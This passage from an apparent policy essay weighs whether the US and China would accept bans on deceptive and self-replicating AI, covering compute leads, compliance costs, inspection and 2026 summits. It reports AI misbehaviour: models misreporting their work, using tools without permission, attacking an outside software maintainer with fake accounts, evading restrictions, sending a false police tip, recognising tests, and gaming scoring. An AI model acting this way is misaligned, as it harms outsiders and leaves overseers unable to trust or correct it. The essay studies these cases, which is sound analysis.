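Operators correct their expectations when they find out that a system has failed, so a system that hides its failures keeps them overconfident for longer. This strengthens the case for honest AI. But overconfidence also weakens the prediction that states will choose controllable systems without an agreement, because an overconfident buyer may not notice which systems are controllable. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when a system is good enough that people want to deploy it but still has serious unsolved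 faults. Several leading models of 2026 fit that description.

### What misbehaviour cost in 2026

In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than the company's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but did worse than its predecessor in alignment tests. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

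By delaying its new model, OpenAI lost the income and publicity that the release would have brought. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day news of the delay came out. In the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) wrote that competition was broadening from stronger models to strong models that act under control (*OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*). The delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

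OpenAI had already lost time that summer. *Path to Astra* describes how the company paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and didn't restart a large training run until 28 August. According to *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, the company now also monitors its models for misbehaviour on a wide scale, which it says uses substantial computing power.

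OpenAI's delay is good evidence for the usefulness argument, because the company had strong commercial reasons to sell a more capable model and still judged it too unreliable. But usefulness may not have been its only reason, and a government at war would face different pressures. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) places the decision amid a wider push in the industry to slow down. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had noted in August, so a scandal would have been expensive.

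The UK AI Security Institute had a more direct failure of control in July. During one of its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, that no harm had resulted. The main consequences for the institute were the work of investigating and the embarrassment of having run a test that attacked an outsider.

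A commander would worry more about the institute's replays of the scenario, in which telling the model that its target was real and unrelated to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. The model often said, in answer to a separate question, that attacking would be harmful. Military hackers who learn that a server belongs to a hospital in a neutral country need to be able to stop the attack by telling the model so. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test, so they may be less restrained in real operations than these results suggest.

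On 9 October, Anthropic reported a series of smaller incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip went to spam, *Fortune* reported, but the police called the two-month delay before Anthropic detected and disclosed it "unacceptable".

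Anthropic considered the effects minimal, yet it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension was probably the larger loss, because it removed a realistic way to test how the company's models behave online. An intelligence agency could lose much more from the same behaviour. An AI agent that left traces on a foreign ministry's website might expose an operation, and the agency would go on planning for two months without knowing.

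These incidents also show why the fault is hard to remove. Operators want an agent that gets around obstacles, since one that gave up at the first error message would be useless for long tasks, but they also need it to recognise which obstacles are prohibitions. Training an agent to be more persistent may improve its scores and also make it more likely to ignore a limit.

### When control gets in the way

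Human approval takes time that a defender may not have. If a missile travelling at one kilometre per second appears 20 kilometres from a ship, the crew has 20 seconds. If an interceptor needs eight seconds to reach the missile, it must launch within 12, so an officer who takes 15 seconds to understand and approve the shot is too late. Navies dealt with this problem decades ago by giving some defensive guns an automatic mode that an officer turns on beforehand and can turn off. The officer keeps some control but no longer decides on each shot.

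AI will spread this problem to more of the battlefield. Horowitz writes that fighting at "machine speed" is attractive because it lets an army act before its opponent has finished deciding. He also warns that leaders who fear losing a conventional war within hours may loosen their control of nuclear weapons. Speed can also help human judgement, because an algorithm that recognised a missile launch sooner would give a leader more time to think.

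Jamming can cut a drone's link to its operator. The drone can then return home, carry on with its last orders, or find a new way to achieve the purpose of those orders. Improvising may win the battle, but nobody can correct or stop the drone while it improvises. If only one side's drones turn back when they lose contact, the other side can defeat them just by jamming.

The best reply comes from mission command, in which an officer can give a subordinate more freedom when they have good reason to trust the subordinate's judgement and honesty. The same applies to a drone that will be out of contact for an hour. Jamming therefore makes a stop button less valuable but makes it more important that the system follows its orders unsupervised. A state could safely send such a system further into jammed territory than a rival could send a less reliable one.

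Any mechanism that lets a state stop its own system also gives an enemy a way to attack it. Someone who stole the shutdown codes for a fleet of drones could halt the whole fleet. Nuclear planners have long faced this difficulty, because they want weapons that always work when the leader orders their use and never work otherwise. Locks on the weapons make unauthorised use less likely, but they add one more part that could fail in a crisis.

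A less controllable system may also be more useful despite its faults. Suppose it achieves 20 percent more per mission than a controllable one but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious failure on each mission. It is the better choice if the damage from a failure is less than the value of 200 of the controllable system's missions. An air force might reasonably accept that risk for cheap drones if a failure meant only losing the drone, but accepting it for missiles near the border of a nuclear power would be reckless.

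The same system would have about a 90 percent chance of flying 100 missions without a serious failure, but almost no chance of flying 10,000. A state might win a short war before it learned of the fault. These figures assume that failures are independent, which is unlikely when every drone runs the same model. An enemy who found an input that confused one drone could use it against all of them on the same day. Khlaaf and West also point out that AI failures differ unpredictably from human ones, so officers with long experience of tired or frightened soldiers may not anticipate them.

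Horowitz expects countries that are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to be more careful with AI. Those that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted by automatic systems. The Soviet Union built one called Perimeter. By most accounts, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected an attack and the General Staff did not respond. A leader who fears losing command in the first minutes of a war may prefer a response that nobody can stop.

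Developers have reasons to tolerate misbehaviour. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety*, estimate that AI laboratories invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe, because the public bears much of the worst risk. They too describe safety as a potential national advantage, but they propose tax credits for safety research, which suggests that customers do not yet pay enough for control to make laboratories supply it.

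A model can also please customers by misbehaving. El and Zou's simulated sellers made more sales as they became more deceptive. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering because the company had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. Military buyers could make the same mistake. If a defence ministry chose between contractors by their models' scores on exercises, a developer whose model had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring would win the contract, and the army would discover the problem after the state had bought the model.

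### Control by the state and limits set by a supplier

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in 2026 shows that "control" can mean two different things. The department had given the company a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic did not allow the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded permission for any lawful use, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms that might serve a foreign adversary. Anthropic went to court in March.

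Neither Anthropic nor the department wanted AI that disobeys its operators. A department spokesman said it had no interest in the two uses Anthropic had ruled out, but the department objected to a private company deciding in advance which lawful orders its products would carry out. Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's position partly on grounds of usefulness. He said leading models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and he offered to work with the department to make them more reliable.

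To a general, a model that refuses a lawful order is less controllable, even if it is working as its developer intended. The general also has less control if the supplier can change or withdraw the model during a war. A government can therefore reject a supplier's safety limit because it wants more control over its AI.

Unlike Anthropic's limits, the proposed red lines would forbid systems that escape or mislead the people in charge. The dispute is therefore poor evidence that Washington would refuse a ban on deceptive AI, but better evidence of whom it would allow to enforce one. Officials who would not let an American company set limits on military AI would probably object even more to foreign inspectors doing so, though they might accept a rule their own government had negotiated.

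Governments that demand models with no restrictions could weaken the control they want. Training a model not to refuse could also make it less honest, so the government would have to test the altered model again.

### How far usefulness and control rise together

Two models OpenAI had in September 2026 show that control can either improve or decline as capability rises. GPT-6 Astra, released early that month, was more capable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and also better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, it drew about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, but less honest and less likely to stay within its instructions.

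Even the good result should be interpreted cautiously. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* argues that developers can't support broad claims about alignment with the number of flags raised during ordinary tasks. A military operation would put the model in situations that never arise in coding work.

GPT-6 Astra was also harder to oversee. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model behaved better in evaluations while its chain of thought became less useful for monitoring. Controllability includes being able to direct, correct, inspect and stop a system, and these abilities don't have to improve together. Operators see every day whether a model follows instructions, so buyers reward developers who improve that. A model whose reasoning nobody can read may do the daily work just as well, so its operators may not notice that they can no longer inspect it properly until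 it has misled them.

A state that wants useful systems therefore has a strong reason to want them to obey and report truthfully, especially in long operations where a failure would be disastrous. It has a weaker reason to inspect them, and very little reason to wait for approval when seconds matter or the link is down. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, accepts that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems but calls for shared limits on them. The company wants the first shared safety check to cover how well people can monitor a model. Its reason, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), is that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors.

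## How much of a national lead would compliance consume?

A state that observes a limit its rival ignores will lose ground, but how much that matters depends on the size of its lead. A five-day delay would hardly matter if the United States were two years ahead of China in AI, but a month's delay would put it behind if its lead were three weeks.

### Alexander's estimate

Scott Alexander (2025), in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, tried to estimate the loss. He started with computing power, because a model's quality depends mainly on how much computing power is used to train it. By his count, the United States had about ten times as much as China in November 2025, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years.

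Alexander then estimated the cost of complying with the rules in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. Under these rules, the largest developers would publish a safety policy and the document that sets out how their models should behave. They would also protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and tell the government about any model that could. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, which do similar tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year respectively, and allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1% to that cost.

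People at AI laboratories told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent. He added perhaps another 1 percent for outside audits and checks on the location of chips, which he expected campaigners to ask for next. If training costs 2 percent more, a tenfold lead in computing shrinks to about 9.8 times.

Chip exports could matter far more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much computing power the United States and China would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much if nobody smuggled chips and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China, the ratio would fall to about two. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200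 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

The rules whose cost Alexander estimated would not stop a developer from letting AI systems improve their successors without anyone's approval. His figure covers testing and reporting, which states would also need under a treaty, but leaves out any capability they would forgo. It is also based on laws that bind only American companies. If the United States and China both kept a treaty, China would have similar costs, and the ratio might not change.

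### Krishnan's reply

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan accepts most of Scott Alexander's points but not his conclusion. He argues that a company can't separate safety work from its other work. People have to wait for one another, so each round of work takes longer. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, but Krishnan thinks it holds the company back by far more than that. He grants that the lawyers presumably prevent enough trouble to be worth it. He also worries that ambitious young researchers would avoid labs with more compliance work, and that rules tend to grow once they exist, as financial regulation did after 2008.

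Krishnan is right that a testing budget is a poor measure of delay. But Alexander's 1 percent already includes a tenfold allowance for complexity, staff and delay, so they disagree about whether tenfold is enough. Neither has good evidence. Alexander's multiplier came from informal conversations, and Krishnan doesn't estimate how much Facebook's lawyers slow the company down. Krishnan's point about hiring is also doubtful. A reader replied that the strong researchers they knew generally wanted to build advanced AI with some care, and that many had joined Anthropic.

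Krishnan also observes that much safety work is ordinary engineering, such as making a model do what the user asked, which developers would pay for even if no law required it.

Both writers think that rules on the users of AI can do more damage than rules on developers. Alexander's example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it every year for discrimination. He thinks China's best chance of winning is in applications like these, and that fear of legal trouble could stop small American organisations from using AI at all. A ban on deceptive AI could have the same effect if every hospital or army unit had to prove that its AI agents were honest. It would be much cheaper for developers to test each model once, before selling it.

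### The lead in late 2026

The American lead in computing is still large. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Alexander's earlier tenfold figure was a rough count made in a different way, so the lower ratio doesn't show that the lead has shrunk.

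China probably has more computing power available than these records suggest. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into the country by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. These estimates leave out computing power that Chinese customers rent from data centres abroad, a practice Epoch AI says is generally legal.

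The gap is wider at the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, projected to reach 141,000 in early 2028. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the equivalent of 1.5 million, and Meta expects to have 3.7 million at one site by January 2028. Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply, Epoch AI expects it to reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

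The lead in models is much shorter. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a smaller gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. On 3 December it was the best model whose weights anyone could download, and it matched a score an American model had reached 93 days earlier.

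Chinese models look weaker on harder tests. In October, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index so that most of it relied on private questions or answers. The gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight one widened from 3 points to 12. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months. British and American government testers also found an earlier Moonshot model well below the leading ones at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

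The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. That suggests near parity, but a percentage doesn't show how long the weaker side would need to catch up. All these comparisons also use models that outsiders can test, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For public models, a lead of three to eight months is a reasonable estimate.

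There is less public information about spending on safety. If Alexander's $25 million stayed fixed, it would be a shrinking share of the total, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training costs rise by a factor of 3.5 each year. But oversight has become more demanding too, as shown by METR's long review of how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their own models. If a treaty required $250 million of such work for a $25 billion training run, and Alexander's tenfold allowance still applied, compliance would add 10 percent to the cost of the run.

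### Converting a cost into days

A loss of computing power can be converted into lost time. Suppose that the computation a developer uses for training grows by a factor g each year, and that a rule takes away a share t of it. The developer has 1 − t left and has to wait for growth to make up the difference, which takes

ln(1/(1 − t))/ln(g) years

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That pace may not last, because Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows the computing power of newly sold chips growing only about 2.5-fold a year. If training runs could grow only that fast, a developer would need longer to recover.

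| Computing power lost | Delay with fivefold growth | Delay with 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 days | 8 days |
| 10% | 24 days | 42 days |
| 50% | 157 days | 276 days |

These figures are only illustrative, because they treat training computation as the sole source of progress, and they probably overstate the delay. With fivefold annual growth, a sevenfold lead in computing power should put American models more than 14 months ahead, about twice the average lead that Epoch AI measured. Alexander thinks most technical advances in one country quickly spread to the other or are stolen. American computing power is also divided among several companies, so no single developer has the whole sevenfold advantage.

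Even so, the formula helps compare policies. Alexander's 2 percent would shorten a lead of three to eight months by about five days. If chip exports reduced a tenfold advantage to a twofold one, the United States would lose a year.

Release delays add to this. A developer that lost 10 percent of its computing power and held each finished model for a two-week review would release it 38 days late. That is about 18 percent of a seven-month lead, and 41 percent of the 93 days that Raschka measured. The review delays wouldn't accumulate across models if the developer could train the next one during the review.

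As Krishnan argues, delay can easily outweigh direct costs. When OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, it lost nearly three times as many days of training as Alexander's 2 percent would take, though better control of its agents might have prevented the loss.

Compliance sets a developer back further over time if it slows research than if it causes a fixed delay. A rule that takes 10 percent of a developer's computing power every year keeps the developer 24 days behind where it would have been, while a rule that makes research 10 percent slower puts it another five weeks behind every year. Alexander treats compliance as a fixed delay, but the friction Krishnan describes would be a lasting slowdown.

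Requiring human approval for self-improvement could also cause a lasting slowdown. If a laboratory stopped work for a two-week review after every 90 days of development, it would lose about 49 days a year. A rival that ignored the rule would erase a 93-day lead in less than two years and a seven-month lead in a little over four.

### When a few weeks matter

Suppose a developer is 24 days ahead of its closest rival. If AI capability doubles every year, the developer's systems are about 5 percent more capable than the rival's. If it doubles every month, they are 74 percent more capable, and if it doubles every week, they are nearly eleven times as capable. If AI systems improve themselves rapidly, a delay of a few weeks could therefore erase a large advantage in capability.

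Krishnan lays out a decision tree. If AI systems start improving themselves quickly and China is close behind, every month counts, and a rule that slows American laboratories could be disastrous. If the United States has a durable tenfold lead in computing, it has time for safety work, and even a six-month delay might be acceptable. If progress stays gradual, the main concern is whether the rules slow down the use of AI.

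A reader of the essay doubted that the first country to reach self-improving AI would necessarily win. Its rival might get there a few months later with systems that improved faster, and overtake it. The leader would have to use its brief advantage to block the rival, for example by buying up the supply of chips. If it couldn't, losing a few weeks of its lead would do much less harm.

Alexander's estimate could also go out of date. He expects China to solve its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s, and accepts that strict safety rules might then affect who is ahead. He concedes that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that ten rules each costing 10 percent could decide a close race. Alexander describes a Chinese strategy of following American models and concentrating on applications. Krishnan thinks those priorities might change before the chip shortage ends, because Liang Wenfeng,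 the head of DeepSeek, believes in superintelligence and the Communist Party can redirect money very quickly.

The same law could therefore be reasonable in one year and dangerous in another. Leaders who thought they were in a close race would also gain more by cheating, which would make inspection more important.

### What inspectors learn

States may refuse inspections even if they intend to comply. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspectors need to see enough to be confident that nobody is cheating, but what they see may also help their own country attack or outcompete the one they inspect. If no level of access is both revealing enough for one side and safe enough for the other, the two sides cannot reach an agreement.

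Coe and Vaynman first work out when a deal can survive without inspectors. Leaving out a discount for later payoffs, and with some of their symbols changed, a state keeps its promise when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]V ≥ λW − k

In each period, a secret weapons programme costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and success reveals it. If it doesn't succeed, the rival's spies detect it with probability τ. The rival can offer a reward of at most V for compliance, and W is what the state would gain from the new weapons compared with being caught and punished.

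Suppose λ is 10 percent, V is 10, W is 40 and k is 1. The state expects to gain 3 by cheating. If spies have only a 5 percent chance of detecting the programme, its expected loss is 1.45, so it cheats. The deal can work if inspectors raise the chance of detection, τ, to about 22 percent. But if they also learn where the country's defences are weak, the rival may do better by breaking the deal and using that information.

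Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

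Coe and Vaynman treat the wages and equipment of inspectors as negligible next to the cost of arming. Proving compliance may therefore harm a state mainly through what its rivals learn, which Alexander's figure of 1 or 2 percent doesn't include. How much a state will accept also depends on its politics. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty about an adversary's domestic politics, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

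### Inspecting AI data centres

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a possible agreement under which the United States and China would tell each other about large AI training runs in advance. Data centres are easier to find than most secret laboratories because they need large buildings, a lot of power and thousands of advanced chips. But the same chips may serve a commercial product and an intelligence agency on the same day. An inspector checking a training run might ask how many chips there were, how they were connected and what they were doing. The answers could reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks were, and which sites did national security work.

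Less intrusive reports can also give away secrets. A series of totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. The rival can keep these reports and analyse them later with better AI. Daley fears a vicious circle in which states restrict access because they are worried about spying, their rivals become less sure that they are complying, and politicians then demand more access. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from outside.

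Daley also warns that a state expecting its lead to become permanent would have little reason to accept monitoring. A warning system appeals most when neither side expects to win outright.

The two red lines would probably require more access than Daley's agreement. A record of computing power doesn't show whether a model misleads its operators or whether a person approved its successor. Inspectors would have to test the model, perhaps for days, and read the laboratory's records of what its researchers had proposed and approved. Those records would amount to a summary of the country's best AI research. A state might agree to show them to a small group of inspectors who could report only whether it had complied, but it would still have to trust them.

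### Checks built into chips

Hardware might let states prove more while revealing less. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last of three reports on the idea, describe an extra processor that would make verifiable claims about an AI chip's past and future use. Rivals would have to trust the processor, so they might design it together or require each chip to contain one from each side. Aarne and Petrie give an example in which this duplication might raise the added cost from 5 to 10 percent. If chips were a developer's only expense and training computation grew fivefold a year, the added cost would then delay the developer by about 22 days instead of 11.

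The scheme would also open the chip supply chain to international inspection. An international body would keep a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. Representatives of each major bloc would watch production, and testers would examine perhaps one finished device in a thousand in detail. The United States, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China, would have to accept Chinese observers in the factories that make them.

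Such tests are better at catching large frauds than small ones. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, testers who sampled one in a thousand would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. With only one altered device, their chance would be 0.1 percent. Aarne and Petrie warn that a single device might be enough to extract a powerful model from the system. The stolen copy could then run on unregistered chips, where nobody could check whether it was copying itself. States would also need to track the powerful chips they already own, which don't have the extra processor.

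Nobody yet knows how well such systems would protect secrets. Daley wants the inspected side to be able to check what the monitoring equipment collected, kept and passed on. He says researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole agreement against a hostile government.

Some checks might increase a country's lead. Alexander counts location tags for chips among the likely costs of future safety rules, but notes that they would make smuggling much easier to stop. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing power, removing all of them would raise the American advantage by half. By the formula above, that would add about 92 days to the American lead, many times the delay from a 1 percent rise in training costs. China might refuse such tags because it would lose computing power it now has.

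## What have the United States and China been willing to promise?

Between November 2024 and November 2026, American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at four meetings. They endorsed human control of nuclear weapons and, by the American account, of other major military operations. They also agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither government promised to forbid autonomous replication or deceptive AI.

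### The nuclear statement of 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting contained a similar statement.

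Biden gave up nothing by agreeing, because the United States had already made a similar commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the declaration was not a formal agreement.

The promise was also narrow, because an AI system could still track incoming missiles and advise a president on how to respond. If it reported an attack that wasn't happening and the president launched missiles in reply, the United States would still have kept its word, because a human would have made the decision. A ban on deceptive AI would address part of that danger.

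### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi discussed AI and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The White House gave economic benefits more prominence than AI. In the title of its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, it promised results for American workers, farmers and industry.

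Experts disagreed about how much the visit had achieved. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said it had helped make the two countries' discussion of AI more pragmatic, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Specialists were more cautious about the new channels in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum at Stanford University.

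The first AI talks of Trump's presidency took place that September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes a meeting in New York between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

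Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) reports that he told Trump "AI must be kept under human control". He also said the two countries should jointly prevent the misuse of AI and "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this as a sign that Trump would continue to oppose guardrails.

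The two governments agreed on less than Xi had called for. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists eight results of the visit. The seventh sets up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Xi's sentence about human control is not on the list, so it is evidence of China's position but not of a joint promise.

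The list also records that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The two governments used different names for the dialogue. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred term. China's list uses the term "AI".

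### Shenzhen and Bessent's remark

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. 杨 and 王 (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remained under human control. Trump suggested closer cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Their report doesn't mention any agreement about military decisions. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

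Bessent went further in a television interview the next day (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He added that agreeing that no major military operation should begin without a human involved had "nothing to do with competition".

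Bessent was claiming that states can accept this restraint without losing strategic capability. But his first two phrases describe different promises. If a human had to be involved in every military decision, navies might have to give up the automatic mode on their defensive guns, which they could keep if the promise covered only major operations. Bessent also didn't say how much human involvement would be enough. An officer who approves a list of a thousand targets without reading it is involved, but has little control over what the AI does.

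For major operations, the claim is probably right at present. No government wants a war that nobody ordered, and commanders have their own reasons for wanting control over their weapons. Generals who already order attacks themselves lose nothing by promising to continue doing so. The promise would weaken a state more if fighting became so fast that a side that waited for human approval usually lost.

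Bessent's remark is still weak evidence about how much capability the promise takes away. He was presenting the agreement as one of the main achievements of the president's trip, so he had reason to say the United States had given up nothing for it.

It is even weaker evidence about the two red lines, because he was talking about military decisions, not replication or deception. A human could order every operation and still rely on a model that hid its failures. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A rule requiring human approval for self-improvement could slow those laboratories, so he might think it would put that lead at risk.

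### What the leaders refused or left out

The United States and China were clearest in refusing to slow AI development. In September, some people in the American technology industry called for a slowdown because they feared losing control of AI. Both presidents rebuffed them, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). Lonergan quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and cites a Chinese five-year plan to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". A slowdown would limit progress in the technology over which the two governments are competing.

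The September agreements also included no means of verification or enforcement. This is less surprising, because a promise to talk needs little verification. The military promise would need it if either side doubted the other, but compliance would be hard to check. A foreign observer who saw a missile leave a ship couldn't tell whether an officer or a program had decided to fire it.

The two countries also failed to settle their dispute over chips. Trump had signalled in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. Reportedly, none had reached China by the Beijing summit because the Communist Party restricted purchases, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls again. The new rules also cover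 chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the big disputes that remained after the meeting.

Relaxing controls on chip exports would strengthen China, whereas a red line would restrain both countries. Chip exports could also shorten the American lead far more than a testing rule would. The US refusal to bargain over chips therefore fits the view that states protect what they consider most valuable.

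China's reluctance to buy the chips complicates this view. Beijing seems willing to do without computing power now so that its own chip industry can grow. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply, and he thought the country was probably many years behind. A government can therefore accept a substantial loss of capability if it expects to be stronger later. But China chose this loss and can reverse it at any time, which would be harder under a treaty.

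### Chinese warnings and mutual suspicion

Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of military AI for years. Lonergan cites a 2021 Chinese position paper which warned that AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. She adds that China sees the risks partly as threats to the security of the regime and the Party. That gives China a reason to want AI that obeys, regardless of what the United States does.

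Xi called for keeping AI under human control at two meetings in a row, in Washington and Shenzhen. Those calls are closer to the subject of the red lines than anything he has agreed to with an American president. The repetition suggests they are probably more than a courtesy, but they don't commit his government to any particular limit.

His concern about control did not lead him to support a slowdown in September either. A government may fear both losing control of AI and a rival building it first.

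Each side also has reason to suspect the other's talk of safety. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. The commentators expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway, and it did so two months after the Washington summit. Chinese officials may therefore doubt that American safety proposals are only about safety.

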